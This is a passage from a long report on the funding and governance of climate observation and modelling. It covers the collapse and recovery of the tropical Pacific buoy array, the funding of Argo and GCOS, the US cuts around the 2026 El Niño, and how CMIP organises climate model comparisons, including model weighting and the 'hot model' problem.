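TOGA and WOCE had planned end dates, but their buoys and floats would be most useful if somebody kept replacing them. Research agencies are poorly suited to this because their grants are short and they choose between proposals partly by what each might discover. A proposal to keep taking the same measurements competes badly with a new idea, even though the record becomes more valuable as it covers more El Niños, about three in ten years and about nine in thirty.

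An interruption loses readings and also makes it harder to compare those before it with those after. Suppose that a stretch of sea is warming by 0.1°C per decade and a replacement thermometer reads 0.05°C too high. If the old and new instruments run side by side for a while, scientists can measure the difference and subtract it. If the old one failed a year before the new one was installed, they cannot tell the difference from a real change in the sea, and the error equals five years of warming. NOAA (2014), in slides for a review of the Seattle laboratory that designed the Pacific buoys, listed common standards, common calibration and comparisons at sea as requirements for a continuous record. The laboratory had made seven such comparisons since 2011 for a new type of buoy.

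The usual remedy is operational funding, which is ongoing money from an agency with a permanent duty to provide a service. The Pacific array nearly failed even after it obtained this funding.

### How the Pacific array lost its ship

In 1996 NOAA commissioned a ship, the *Ka'imimoana*, to service the array. A year later the US Congress authorised long-term support for the moorings as part of an operational system for observing El Niño. By the start of 2000 Japan's marine research agency, JAMSTEC, had taken over the sites west of 165°E with its own TRITON buoys. NOAA later transferred the American part of the array from its Seattle laboratory to the National Data Buoy Center, an office of the National Weather Service.

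The transfer gave the array an operational owner but did not guarantee enough ship time. Buoys wear out and fishing crews damage them, so NOAA's standard was to service the moorings twice a year. In June 2012 it laid up the ship *Ka'imimoana* and scheduled no more cruises until January 2013. NOAA's *Tropical moored buoy implementation panel* (2012), the record of a meeting in Jakarta that autumn, reports that as a result 20 of the 55 American moorings had stopped working, including almost all of those on two lines in the eastern Pacific, and the array was returning 55 per cent of its daily data. The temporary replacement ship had 183 days for the array in 2013, about three-quarters of what the normal schedule required.

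*The Revitalized Tropical Atmosphere-Ocean Array (TAO)* reports that the share of data available from the array had fallen to 28 per cent by March 2014. NOAA then sent six cruises in one year to service the buoys. Availability passed 50 per cent by the end of July, and GOOS's *NOAA TAO Equatorial Pacific Ocean Data Availability Exceeds Targets* records that it stayed above the 80 per cent target from November.

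The shortage of ship time explains the collapse of the TAO array better than any lack of skill at the buoy centre, because the array recovered within a year under the same operational office once ships returned. The Seattle laboratory evidently saw some connection with the change from research to operational management, since its slides on "The Collapse of TAO" show that change beside the retirement of the ship. Physics Today's *NOAA struggles to maintain Pacific weather prediction system* (2014) blamed drastic budget cuts in 2012.

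Other moored arrays depend on ships in the same way. When the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted cruises in the Indian Ocean, data return from the array there fell from 87 per cent in December 2019 to 2 per cent three years later.

### Japan's withdrawal from the western Pacific

Unlike the American moorings, most of the Japanese ones did not return to service. In 2012 JAMSTEC was planning to remove three buoys along 130° east, outside the official array, for lack of money, and it expected 10 per cent less ship time over the next two years. By February 2016, according to The Japan Times' *Japan's budget cutbacks handicap monitoring of changes in Pacific Ocean* (2016), Japan had cut the number of its buoys in the western Pacific by about half and planned to take another four or five out of service the following year. Under plans for 2021, two more sites would close and one would remain.

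The Jakarta panel had recognised that every country El Niño affects benefits from the array, but only the United States and Japan were paying substantially for it. Indonesia had placed one mooring on the equator. To attract other contributors, the panel could do no more than propose inviting forecasting centres to its next meeting and suggest that the array might change its name to recognise new contributors.

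### The redesign of the Pacific observing system

NOAA and JAMSTEC asked for an international review, and an ocean panel that the WCRP shares with the global observing systems supported it. A workshop in California in January 2014 recommended a project to redesign the whole system, and the Tropical Pacific Observing System 2020 project (TPOS 2020) began that year. Its final report describes it as a response to the crisis in both arrays. *Tropical Pacific Observing System* adds that the project was meant to improve governance and risk management, since the decisions of two agencies had endangered the entire array.

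The planners asked what each instrument did best. A mooring stays in one place and takes frequent, simultaneous readings of the sea and the air above it. A float drifts but measures temperature and salinity in much finer vertical detail. Satellites cover the whole surface. TPOS 2020's *Tropical Pacific Observing System 2020 at GOOS SC 10-2* therefore recommended that the moorings concentrate on the exchange of heat between sea and air and on the mixed layer, the well-stirred water near the surface. It also recommended doubling the density of Argo floats in the region. 28 new floats from China and others from the United States later brought the region close to that target.

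The Argo floats could not simply replace the moorings. Forecasting centres have generally found the moorings at least as useful as the floats near the equator, although errors in the forecasting models make such comparisons hard to interpret.

*Landmark buoys across the tropical Pacific Ocean get a makeover* describes NOAA's plan for its part of the array. NOAA would drop 12 of the 55 sites and add five, leaving 48. The new buoys would measure the mixed layer at five to seven more depths and report every ten minutes instead of every hour. NOAA planned to deploy 15 of them in fiscal years 2025 and 2026 and the rest in 2027, thirteen years after the work began.

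The project gave agencies an agreed list of priorities, which is valuable when money is short. It probably also helped China add floats where they were most useful. But it could not make Japan keep its moorings, and the American ones would have needed some modernisation anyway after the loss of the ship.

### Argo and the repeat ship sections

Argo, which grew out of the WOCE floats, has about 4,000 instruments. Every ten days, a typical float sinks to two kilometres and takes readings on its way up.

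Argo fails more slowly than a moored array because nobody has to visit the floats. If each float lasts about five years, contributors must deploy about 800 a year to keep the number steady. If they all stopped deploying floats, the network would lose roughly a fifth of them in the first year. This slow decline gives governments time to respond but also makes a cut easier to overlook.

National programmes buy the Argo floats, and the United States has provided about half of them. Much of the American money comes through NOAA's research arm, and universities and oceanographic institutes do a large part of the work. Argo has long-term commitments in practice, but several countries still fund it through research budgets.

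The newer floats that measure ocean chemistry depend more directly on grants. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation awarded $53 million over five years for 500 of them. In *These Ocean Floats Offer Unique Early-Warning Capabilities. We Shouldn’t Let Them Go* (November 2026), Bif and Jones argued for keeping this network, which was showing how El Niño affected the nutrients that fisheries depend on.

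The repeat ship sections, now coordinated internationally as GO-SHIP, continue WOCE's survey on more than 50 lines, most of which ships revisit about once a decade. The ships can measure the half of the ocean's volume that is too deep for ordinary Argo floats. Their accurate salinity readings also help scientists correct data from the floats, which they rarely recover for recalibration.

National research funders usually pay for these sections cruise by cruise. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and NOAA share the cost. A section surveyed once a decade needs new funding approval each time, often from officials who had no part in the previous decision. This makes the sections more dependent on research money than Argo or the American moorings.

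The share of ocean observing that depends on short grants is hard to calculate, because one cruise may combine a grant with ship time from an agency's regular budget. The European Commission considers ocean observation fragmented and dependent on short-term research funding, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches OceanEye to boost ocean observation*. A November 2025 status report, summarised by Meteorological Technology International, found that observations from ships and drifting buoys were declining. The ship figures include more than research cruises, so they do not show how many repeat sections are overdue.

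### The two global observing systems

Two international bodies try to keep these measurements going. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) dates from 1992 and covers the atmosphere, land, ice and ocean. It maintains a list of Essential Climate Variables and sets out how well countries should observe each one. In *GCOS Speech*, Krug (2025) told a United Nations climate conference that GCOS also reports gaps and proposes ways to close them. The Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), led by the IOC, coordinates sustained ocean observations. A centre run by the IOC and WMO monitors its networks.

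Like the WCRP, GCOS and GOOS use instruments that other organisations own. GCOS cannot force countries to meet its requirements, and neither system can tax its members to fill a gap. According to the European Commission's *Reinforcing global ocean observation*, 64 countries contribute to GOOS, but nine of them fund 90 per cent of the observations. One large contributor can therefore do serious damage by withdrawing.

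Governments can ask one another for money under the United Nations climate convention, but they have done so in cautious language. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, the UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026) noted "with concern" the declining support for long-term records. It "encouraged" developed countries to give more, without naming a sum or a deadline. According to Pardikar's *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (2026), the agreed conclusions call on parties to increase support in accordance with the convention's Article 5, under which countries cooperate on climate science and data. That wording covers every party and leaves open who should pay.

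Even a formal obligation to pay does not guarantee payment. WMO's members owe it annual contributions, but Pardikar reports that by December 2026 the United States owed about 30.1 million Swiss francs for 2025 and 2026. GCOS, which depends on voluntary support, is in a weaker position. Fischer (2025) warned in *GCOS Statement to COP30-SBSTA63* that the GCOS secretariat would close after 2027 without new money.

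### American cuts and the El Niño of 2026

The United States matters more to ocean observing than any other country. In early 2014, according to Physics Today, it owned 55 moorings in the Pacific array, more than four-fifths of the total, and Japan owned about a dozen. Japan has since withdrawn most of its moorings.

The administration's 2026 budget request proposed abolishing NOAA's research arm, which includes the Seattle laboratory, but Congress kept the research arm in the spending law passed in January 2026. The request also recommended ending work on the next generation of Earth science satellites, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*.

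Other cuts did go ahead, and in October 2026 former officials and scientists said that cuts had severely hampered NOAA's forecasting and research, according to SEJ's *Trump’s Cuts Have Exposed US To ‘Cascade’ Of El Niño Dangers* (2026). They know the agency well, but many of them opposed the cuts, and they did not separate the effects of losing staff from those of losing instruments.

The clearest American loss of instruments was in a different network, the Ocean Observatories Initiative. This National Science Foundation research facility had about 900 sensors at sites including the north-east Pacific and the Irminger Sea near Greenland. By June 2026 the administration was moving to shut it down. Cyprus Mail's *EU launches OceanEye initiative as US scales back ocean monitoring programmes* (2026) puts its value at around 320 million euros and its annual budget at 48 million. According to Gizmodo's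 *Trump Is Scrapping 900 Deep Sea Sensors Used to Track El Niño*, one of its scientists regretted that it had only just reached a ten-year record, long enough to give "some hints" about change. The state climatologist of Illinois told DTN (2026) that forecasts could become less skilful without the data.

In November 2026 WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, warned that no moored buoys were operating near the equator across a large part of the western Pacific, a region that helps shape El Niño (PINA, *Pacific Ocean monitoring at risk*, 2026). The closure does not explain this gap. Most of the area lies west of the American moorings, where Japan had been removing buoys for a decade, so Japanese decisions probably contributed more than American ones.

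The gap also did not prevent a useful forecast of the 2026 event. The greater harm may be that scientists learn less from it. During the last strong El Niño, in 2015–16, American agencies increased their research, hoping to improve forecasts. Sommer (2026), in *Studying this super El Niño could save lives*, wrote that they would not match that effort in 2026.

The European Union offered to cover part of the American gap through an initiative called OceanEye. By September 2026, the EU and Canada had secured pledges of at least 211 million euros for an alliance of 30 countries and the EU, according to Reuters' *EU and Canada secure €211 million for ocean observation activities* (2026). The EU pledged 92 million euros and Canada pledged 82 million Canadian dollars (about 51 million euros) over five years, so together they appear to account for about two-thirds of the total. The Brussels Times'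 *EU and Canada launch €220m global alliance to track ocean changes* (2026) notes that the pledges include equipment and in-kind help as well as money.

Of the EU's 92 million euros, 50 million was for GOOS, roughly what the Ocean Observatories Initiative cost to run for a year. The Commission had criticised the field's reliance on short-term research funding, but its first response was also research funding, all of it from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. A European law on ocean observation, due by the end of 2026, might provide something more permanent.

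### Whether researchers or agencies should run the instruments

Researchers have a strong claim to keep control of observing systems because they notice errors that would matter little to a weather forecaster. In 2006 the oceanographers John Lyman, Josh Willis and Gregory Johnson reported that the upper ocean had cooled rapidly since 2003. A year later they traced most of the cooling to some Argo floats that had assigned temperatures to the wrong depths and to older disposable probes that read too warm. They found these errors because they were using the data to answer a demanding question. An office that judges itself by the percentage of data delivered could meet its target with slightly wrong readings.

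Running an array for decades does little for a scientist's research career. Scientists earn promotion by publishing, and few journals publish papers on routine maintenance such as replacing batteries. Research funders can also change priorities when a project is no longer new. FGGE's last working buoys, for example, depended on money collected from delegates.

Both halves of the Pacific array ran short of money and ship time after 2012. The half under an operational office recovered, while the half under a research agency mostly disappeared. NOAA had authorisation from Congress and a public target of 80 per cent, so its managers had to explain the failure. Two cases cannot establish whether the type of agency made the difference, especially as the countries differed in how much they could spend. The events of 2012 also show that an agency's budget is stable only while its government supports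 it.

An agency and researchers can divide the work, with the agency paying for the ships and basic instruments while the researchers check the data and test improvements. Between 2016 and 2020, for example, scientists added sensors at extra depths to a few buoys in NOAA's Pacific array, which researchers no longer ran. At one site, data from the old sensors suggested that some pulses of heat had mixed down 20 metres, but the new sensors showed that they had stopped within 5. At other times heat reached 60 metres, not 50. The researchers' work improved the array, because NOAA included more closely spaced sensors in its new design.

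## Comparing climate models: what CMIP does and what its critics say

The WCRP's Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the experiments that modelling centres run on their own climate models. "Coupled" means that each model joins an atmosphere to an ocean, and usually to land and sea ice.

Slingo and colleagues had no doubt that CMIP was one of the WCRP's great successes, and the IPCC relies heavily on it for projections. Its critics object that it takes too much of the modelling centres' time, that people who use it count closely related models as independent evidence, and that its sixth phase included models that simulate implausibly fast warming. Some would prefer to pool funding in a few very large modelling centres.

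### How the comparison works

A WCRP working group on coupled modelling has overseen CMIP since 1997, and a small panel designs the experiments after consulting the centres. Each design specifies what to change, what to keep fixed and how long to run the model.

Specialists then supply common inputs, called forcings, which describe outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanic eruptions, land use and the brightness of the sun. For CMIP7, the current phase, the greenhouse gas data cover 43 gases and the land-use data go back to the year 850. If each centre used its own estimates, it would be hard to tell whether two models disagreed because of their physics or their inputs. But a mistake in a common input affects every model.

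Since the third phase, centres have also had to give each variable a standard name, such as "pr" for precipitation, and store it with standard units and labels. A program that reads one model's output can then read the others'. Rewriting the files was a burden for the centres, so the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, wrote software to help them.

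The centres publish the files through the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), an archive spread over about 30 linked sites. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a history by people who helped to run the project, explains that Livermore originally distributed all the data. While planning CMIP5, Livermore realised it could not handle the expected demand alone and asked international partners for help.

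Each centre pays for its own runs, mostly with national money. The European Space Agency hosts CMIP's project office, according to ESA's *What is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project?*, and the office has provided full-time staff since 2020. Neither the office nor the WCRP buys computing time for the centres.

### From one experiment to 322

Model comparison is older than CMIP. In the 1980s researchers compared the parts of climate models that calculate radiation, and found that the results differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre even for clear skies. A doubling of carbon dioxide changes the Earth's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. Later that decade, an international project applied the same change in sea temperature to 19 atmospheric models and found that clouds were the main reason their estimates of climate sensitivity differed.

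The US Department of Energy started that project, and in 1989 it founded the Livermore programme. Free time on the laboratory's computers attracted 12 groups to the next comparison, which covered the atmosphere from 1979 to 1988. Many of these groups had never been able to run their models for more than one simulated year. A WCRP steering group then extended the method to coupled models. The group worked out the plan after a workshop in California in October 1994, and CMIP began in 1995.

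An American agency had therefore paid for much of the groundwork before CMIP existed. The WCRP added a standing group in which centres from many countries could agree on the next set of experiments. Before each phase, the organisers ask the centres whether they want another, and CMIP would end without the centres' support.

Durack and colleagues give these figures for its growth:

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Variables requested | Data |
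|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 23 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | 28 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 143 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 986 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 2,062 | more than 16 petabytes |

There was no official CMIP4 because the CMIP panel skipped a number to match the IPCC's fifth report. The number of modelling groups rose from 26 in CMIP5 to 49 in CMIP6, and the CMIP6 groups contributed about 100 models.

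CMIP3 probably changed climate research more than CMIP's later growth did. Before model comparison projects, modelling groups and their close collaborators did most of the analysis of their own models. In CMIP's early phases, outside researchers had to register a project to use the data. CMIP3 opened its archive to anyone, including students, and its models simulated the twentieth century, so researchers could check them directly against observations.

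Most of CMIP6's extra experiments came from 22 specialised comparisons, on subjects such as clouds, ice sheets and volcanic eruptions. To gain approval, the organisers of each comparison needed commitments from at least eight modelling groups. For CMIP7, the panel has chosen about 30 optional experiments from such comparisons instead of endorsing whole ones. This set is called the Assessment Fast Track because it is meant to be ready for the next IPCC report. The specialists can run their other experiments on their own timetables.

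### The experiments every model must run

Every participating centre must run a small set of entry experiments, known as the DECK. The name stands for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, set out the current version:

- **Control:** The model runs for at least 400 years under the conditions of 1850. This shows its natural swings and any slow drift.
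- **Abrupt quadrupling:** Carbon dioxide jumps to four times its pre-industrial level and stays there for 300 years.
- **Gradual rise:** Carbon dioxide increases by 1 per cent a year for 150 years.
- **Historical run:** The model simulates 1850 to 2021 with the best estimates of past outside influences.
- **Atmosphere only:** The atmosphere responds to observed sea temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 2021.
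- **Forcing runs:** Three 30-year runs with a fixed sea surface measure how strongly carbon dioxide and other human influences disturb the model's energy balance.

The quadrupling experiment provides the usual estimate of climate sensitivity. Just after the jump, the model Earth takes in more energy than it emits, and the imbalance shrinks as the planet warms. Suppose the imbalance starts at 8 watts per square metre and has fallen to 3 after 4°C of warming. At that rate, 1.25 watts per degree, it would reach zero at 6.4°C. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each has roughly the same effect, so the sensitivity, which is the warming from one doubling, is about 3.2°C.

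Model results do not fall on a perfectly straight line, because cloud and ocean patterns change during the warming. Dunne and colleagues therefore recommend 300 years for this run, twice as long as in earlier phases, to make the estimate more reliable.

At the recommended lengths, the entry experiments require about 1,000 simulated years of the full coupled model. Running them one after another would take more than three months with a model that simulates ten years a day. It would have taken about ten years with the largest models of 1974, which ran at a hundred times real time.

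### The burden on modelling centres

The entry experiments are relatively easy to justify because centres usually run most of them anyway while developing a model. The optional experiments add much more work. Running every coupled experiment in the CMIP7 fast track would take roughly 4,500 more simulated years, based on the experiment lengths in its design, even without extending the projections beyond 2100. Staff also have to prepare the inputs, check and convert the output, and document the model.

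In CMIP6 the panel tried to combine the requests from many separate comparisons into one list. Centres could choose from it, but many saw it as a single enormous demand and were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC. Dunne and colleagues, who designed CMIP7 partly in response to such complaints, acknowledge that modelling centres bear most of the cost, while other scientists get much of the credit for papers that analyse the results.

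The groups that compile the common inputs have a similar problem. Every centre needs their data, but they have no dedicated long-term funding and depend on national grants awarded for other priorities. If one small group loses money or staff, an input can be late or out of date for every centre.

The most serious complaint is that running models has displaced work on improving them. Slingo and colleagues heard evidence that the priority given to CMIP and the IPCC may have held back other work on coupled models, especially their development. A WCRP advisory council had counted 67 modelling projects in the programme, and only a small fraction of them concerned model development. The review panel recommended a new working group on model development.

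This evidence shows a gap in the WCRP's activities but does not establish that CMIP caused it. A count of projects is a poor guide to how many people work on each, and centres do much of their development outside the WCRP. CMIP can also help developers, since an error that appears in many models is easier to recognise as a common problem. Still, the same few experts often prepare CMIP runs and develop the model, so a larger request could plausibly leave them less time for development.

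CMIP's organisers have responded by making the fast track explicitly optional and trying to free the specialised comparisons from the common deadline. According to CMIP (2026), specialists will be able to submit their own data requests through a simpler procedure after the first round of production. This should reduce the pressure, although centres that want to appear in the IPCC's report will still have a strong reason to run the optional experiments.

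The changes will probably reduce administrative work more than data storage. More than half of CMIP6's data came from its core and future-scenario experiments, and CMIP7 keeps both kinds. On model development, the WCRP reported in April 2026 that its working group was launching a forum called Frontiers in Earth System Modelling. The forum can help developers exchange ideas, but it does not provide modelling centres with more programmers.

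### When related models count as separate votes

Climate models are not a random sample of possible climates. Centres borrow one another's code, and some submit several versions of the same model. If 20 models predict heavy warming and 10 predict moderate warming, it does not follow that heavy warming is twice as likely. Critics call the practice of judging likelihood by counting models "model democracy", a phrase that the Swiss climate scientist Reto Knutti used in *The end of model democracy?* (2010).

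Kuma and colleagues traced this borrowing in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023). They reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved alike, so a family with many members influences an ordinary average more than its independent evidence justifies.

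Knutti and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (2017). It gives a model more weight if it matches observations well and less if it resembles other models:

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) ÷ [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

- wᵢ is the weight of model i, before the researcher scales all the weights to add up to 1.
- Dᵢ is the distance between the model and observations, such as its average error in past temperature and pressure.
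- Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model i and another model j, and the sum covers all the other models.
- σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weight falls as a model's error grows, and how similar two models must be to count as near-copies.

The numerator is larger for models that perform better. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and close to 2 for a model with one near-copy.

Suppose that models A and B are closely related and both predict 5°C of warming, while model C is unrelated to them and predicts 3°C. A and B are each 0.5 from the observations, and C is 0.3 from them. A and B are 0.1 apart, and each is 1.0 from C. Both σ values are 0.5.

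| Model | Performance (top line) | Similarity (bottom line) | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The ordinary average is 4.3°C. Correcting only for similarity lowers it to 4.0°C, because A and B now count as little more than one model. Adding the performance weights lowers it to 3.7°C.

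The result depends on judgement, especially in choosing σ_D. In this example, doubling it to 1.0 raises the weighted average to 3.9°C, and halving it to 0.25 lowers the average to 3.1°C and leaves A and B with almost no weight. Researchers must also decide which observations matter, because a model can reproduce today's rainfall well and still simulate the response to extra carbon dioxide badly.

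Researchers can test a method of weighting climate models by treating one model as if it were the real world. They use that model's simulated past to weight the other models, then check whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future. Brunner and colleagues did this with CMIP5 models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020), and weighting improved the predictions by about 17 per cent on average. When they applied the method to CMIP6 under very high emissions, average warming by the end of the century, relative to 1995–2014, fell from 4.1 to 3.7°C.

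Equal weights can nevertheless be safer. Weigel and colleagues showed in *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections* (2010) that badly chosen weights can worsen projections more than well-chosen weights improve them. This matters most for regional rainfall, where natural variability makes it hard to tell whether a model performs well because of skill or chance.

Weighting the models cannot correct an error they all share. Satellites and ships have recorded strong warming in the western tropical Pacific and slight cooling in the east, but CMIP6 models on average simulate a different pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the models' range or outside it. Scientists do not know how much of the mismatch comes from natural variability and how much from errors in how the models respond to greenhouse gases.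 The pattern affects clouds, and through them global warming, so it is the subject of one of CMIP7's four main research questions.

### The hot models of CMIP6

The CMIP5 models had climate sensitivities between 2.1 and 4.7°C. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (2020), Zelinka and colleagues found a range of 1.8 to 5.6°C among 27 CMIP6 models. Ten of these models exceeded 4.5°C, the top of the range that the IPCC then considered likely.

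Zelinka and colleagues traced the increase mainly to clouds outside the tropics. In many of the new models, low clouds there shrank or reflected less sunlight as the planet warmed, which amplified the warming. CMIP's rules had admitted the hot models, but all the centres had run the same quadrupling experiment under its common design, which allowed the researchers to find the cause.

The high sensitivity values were not obviously wrong at first, since several came from respected centres whose new models simulated some features of present-day clouds better than the old ones. But they fitted poorly with other evidence. In *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (2020), Tokarska and colleagues found that many of the high-sensitivity models simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed. In *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate*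 (2020), Zhu and colleagues tested a prominent American model, with a sensitivity of about 5°C, on the warm Eocene climate of some 50 million years ago. The model produced tropical land temperatures above 55°C, too hot for the rainforests that left fossils there.

Some of the hot models were also related. The British HadGEM3 and UKESM1 both had sensitivities above 5°C, but UKESM1 is built on a version of HadGEM3, so their results were not really independent. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting models by ancestry explained part of the difference in sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

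In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of individual processes, the temperature record and past climates, partly following a 2020 WCRP assessment. It did not use the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. For the first time, it adjusted its main projections of global temperature to agree with this assessment and with observed warming, instead of simply averaging the models.

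Many other researchers continued to download the raw data and average them. Hausfather and four colleagues warned against this in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* (2022). They advised people studying impacts to examine, where possible, what happens at a given level of global warming rather than in a given year. If one model reaches 2°C in 2040 and another in 2055, a researcher can compare the first model's rainfall in 2040 with the second's in 2055. The hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its simulation of a 2°C world may still be useful.

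This approach does not suit every question. A city planning a sea wall needs to know when the water will rise, and ice sheets respond to how long warming lasts as well as its size. For these questions, Hausfather and colleagues recommended using the IPCC's adjusted temperatures or selecting models by their transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide doubles in the gradual-rise experiment, after about 70 years. They suggested keeping models with values between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range.

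Discarding the hot models could remove realistic local outcomes. In *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (2024), Swaminathan and colleagues examined heavy rain, drought and fire weather in several regions and found little or no relationship with a model's global sensitivity in most cases. Hot models can also help planners explore unlikely but very damaging futures. The best choice of models depends on the question, and a weakness of CMIP6 was that many users had to work this out for themselves.

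CMIP7 still sets no upper limit on a model's sensitivity. Its organisers have instead built a Rapid Evaluation Framework, which automatically compares new results with observations and publishes the scores beside the data. They had launched it by April 2026, with a public dashboard and guidance for users. This should expose some poor models sooner, if users check the scores before choosing their data.

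### The proposal for "a CERN for climate"

A more radical criticism is that CMIP spreads scarce money over too many similar, rather coarse models. Many CMIP6 models used atmospheric grid boxes about 100 kilometres wide, far larger than a storm cloud, so they still relied on approximate formulas for tropical convection. Models with grid boxes one to a few kilometres wide can simulate large storm clouds directly.

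The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples the number of columns of air and requires time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computing. Going from 100 kilometres to 1 multiplies the computing by 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, before adding extra layers.

Supporters argue that countries should therefore share the expense, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The British physicist Tim Palmer has promoted the comparison for more than a decade. In *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change* (2019), Palmer and the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens argued that current models' errors were too large for many practical needs and that gradual improvement would not be enough. Julia Slingo, who had chaired the 2018 review of the WCRP, led a similar proposal in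 *Ambitious partnership needed for reliable climate prediction* (2022). These plans usually involve a small federation of centres with dedicated supercomputers and permanent engineering staff, rather than one building.

The strongest scientific case for very fine global models is extreme rainfall, which coarse models simulate poorly and which local planners most need to know about. Dunne and colleagues accept that very fine models may be better for studying clouds, but they do not agree that these should replace CMIP's models, because questions about carbon, ecosystems and ice require long simulations of many interacting parts.

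The length of those simulations is a difficulty. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), Klocke and colleagues ran a model with a grid spacing of 1.25 kilometres at about 146 simulated days per day, on one of the world's largest supercomputers. At that speed, the CMIP7 entry experiments would take seven years if run one after another. Scientists would also want repeated runs to separate climate change from natural variability. Machine-learning emulators, which learn to imitate a slow model, could supply many of these runs using less computing, though they would also reproduce that model's errors.

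Finer grids do not remove all the uncertain formulas, either, because cloud droplets, soot particles and soil microbes remain far too small to simulate individually. Adding detail does not always improve results. In CMIP6, the only model that represented soil microbes explicitly was among the worst at simulating soil carbon. Dunne and colleagues interpret this as a more realistic process revealing errors elsewhere in the model. Higher resolution could expose similar errors.

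Critics of centralisation also want to keep independent models, because disagreement between them reveals uncertainty that a single model would not show. Supporters can reply that CMIP's roughly 100 models belong to only 12 families, so they are much less diverse than their number suggests. Three or four well-funded centres could preserve some diversity if they deliberately used different methods. But they might recruit the best programmers from smaller groups and leave many countries without their own expertise.

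The philosophers Joel Katzav and Wendy Parker considered such arguments in *The future of climate modeling* (2015). They concluded that high-resolution models, simpler models that aid understanding and a wider variety of models would complement one another, but that limited money would probably force a choice among them. A fund for large centres would be easier to support if it used new money than if it took money from existing groups.

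The choice is also political. The WCRP can coordinate national centres without owning them, but it could not build a shared facility unless governments committed money for many years. A few central facilities could also be as vulnerable as the Pacific buoys to one large contributor withdrawing. The European Union has taken a partial step towards shared facilities with Destination Earth, which produces global climate simulations at grid spacings of 5 to 10 kilometres. It supplements CMIP and does not replace the national centres.

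### Moving CMIP7 towards regular production

Many users of CMIP's data now need updates more often than a research project provides them. The historical inputs for CMIP6 stopped in 2014, so for later years the models used assumptions about emissions, volcanoes and the sun. CMIP7 extends the historical inputs to 2021, but no further, because estimates of more recent air pollution are less certain. The inputs will again be several years old by the time scientists analyse the results.

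Dunne and colleagues note that several scientists, including Stevens, have argued that a more continuous service might meet practical needs better than occasional research phases. They add that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the capacity to provide one. CMIP has therefore begun with the inputs. According to ESA, a group worked on the plan through 2024 and 2025 and made annual updates of the historical inputs its first priority.

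The informal consortium that produces the inputs has no official duty to continue. In May 2025, the Joint Scientific Committee decided to seek a mandate from WMO for this work, hoping it would help attract lasting funds (WCRP, 2025). CMIP's leaders had suggested an arrangement like the one for WMO's annual forecasts of the next few years' climate, to which designated centres contribute regularly.

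The committee's list of actions and decisions from April 2026 does not mention a mandate. However, Dunne (2026), in *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, reported funding for extending the inputs through a tender from the Copernicus Climate Change Service, the European Union's provider of climate data. CMIP also had a substantial part in two new Horizon Europe projects. The Copernicus money is closer to operational funding, because that service needs current data for its own users, but it still depends on a contract that can end.

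Over the following year, CMIP planned to test annual updates and to set up a permanent panel on inputs. It was also developing the idea of producing new climate projections every five years, to match the reviews of progress under the Paris Agreement. In March 2026, modellers and users discussed plans for this "sustained operational mode" at a workshop in Kyoto, according to the German climate computing centre (DKRZ, 2026).

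The archive is a more immediate risk. Scientists can use CMIP only if they can find and download its data, but neither CMIP nor the WCRP has a formal agreement with ESGF. In May 2025 CMIP's leaders warned that worldwide shortages of money and staff were endangering open access. The committee asked for a more formal relationship by its 2026 session. There was still no agreement at that session, and the committee instructed the secretariat and CMIP's leaders to pursue a memorandum of understanding before its next meeting, in the last quarter of 2026. It also wanted a similar memorandum with the consortium of economic modellers who supply the scenarios of future emissions.

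A memorandum could settle who decides on standards, how much notice a site must give before closing and who should rescue its data. It would not by itself pay for disks or staff, because the institutions that run the archive depend on their own funders. Similarly, a WMO mandate would give agencies a reason to support the inputs but could not compel them to do so. Dunne asked the committee whether the WCRP, as a research programme, would need a different structure to oversee regular production.

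## How IPCC reports set the timetable for research

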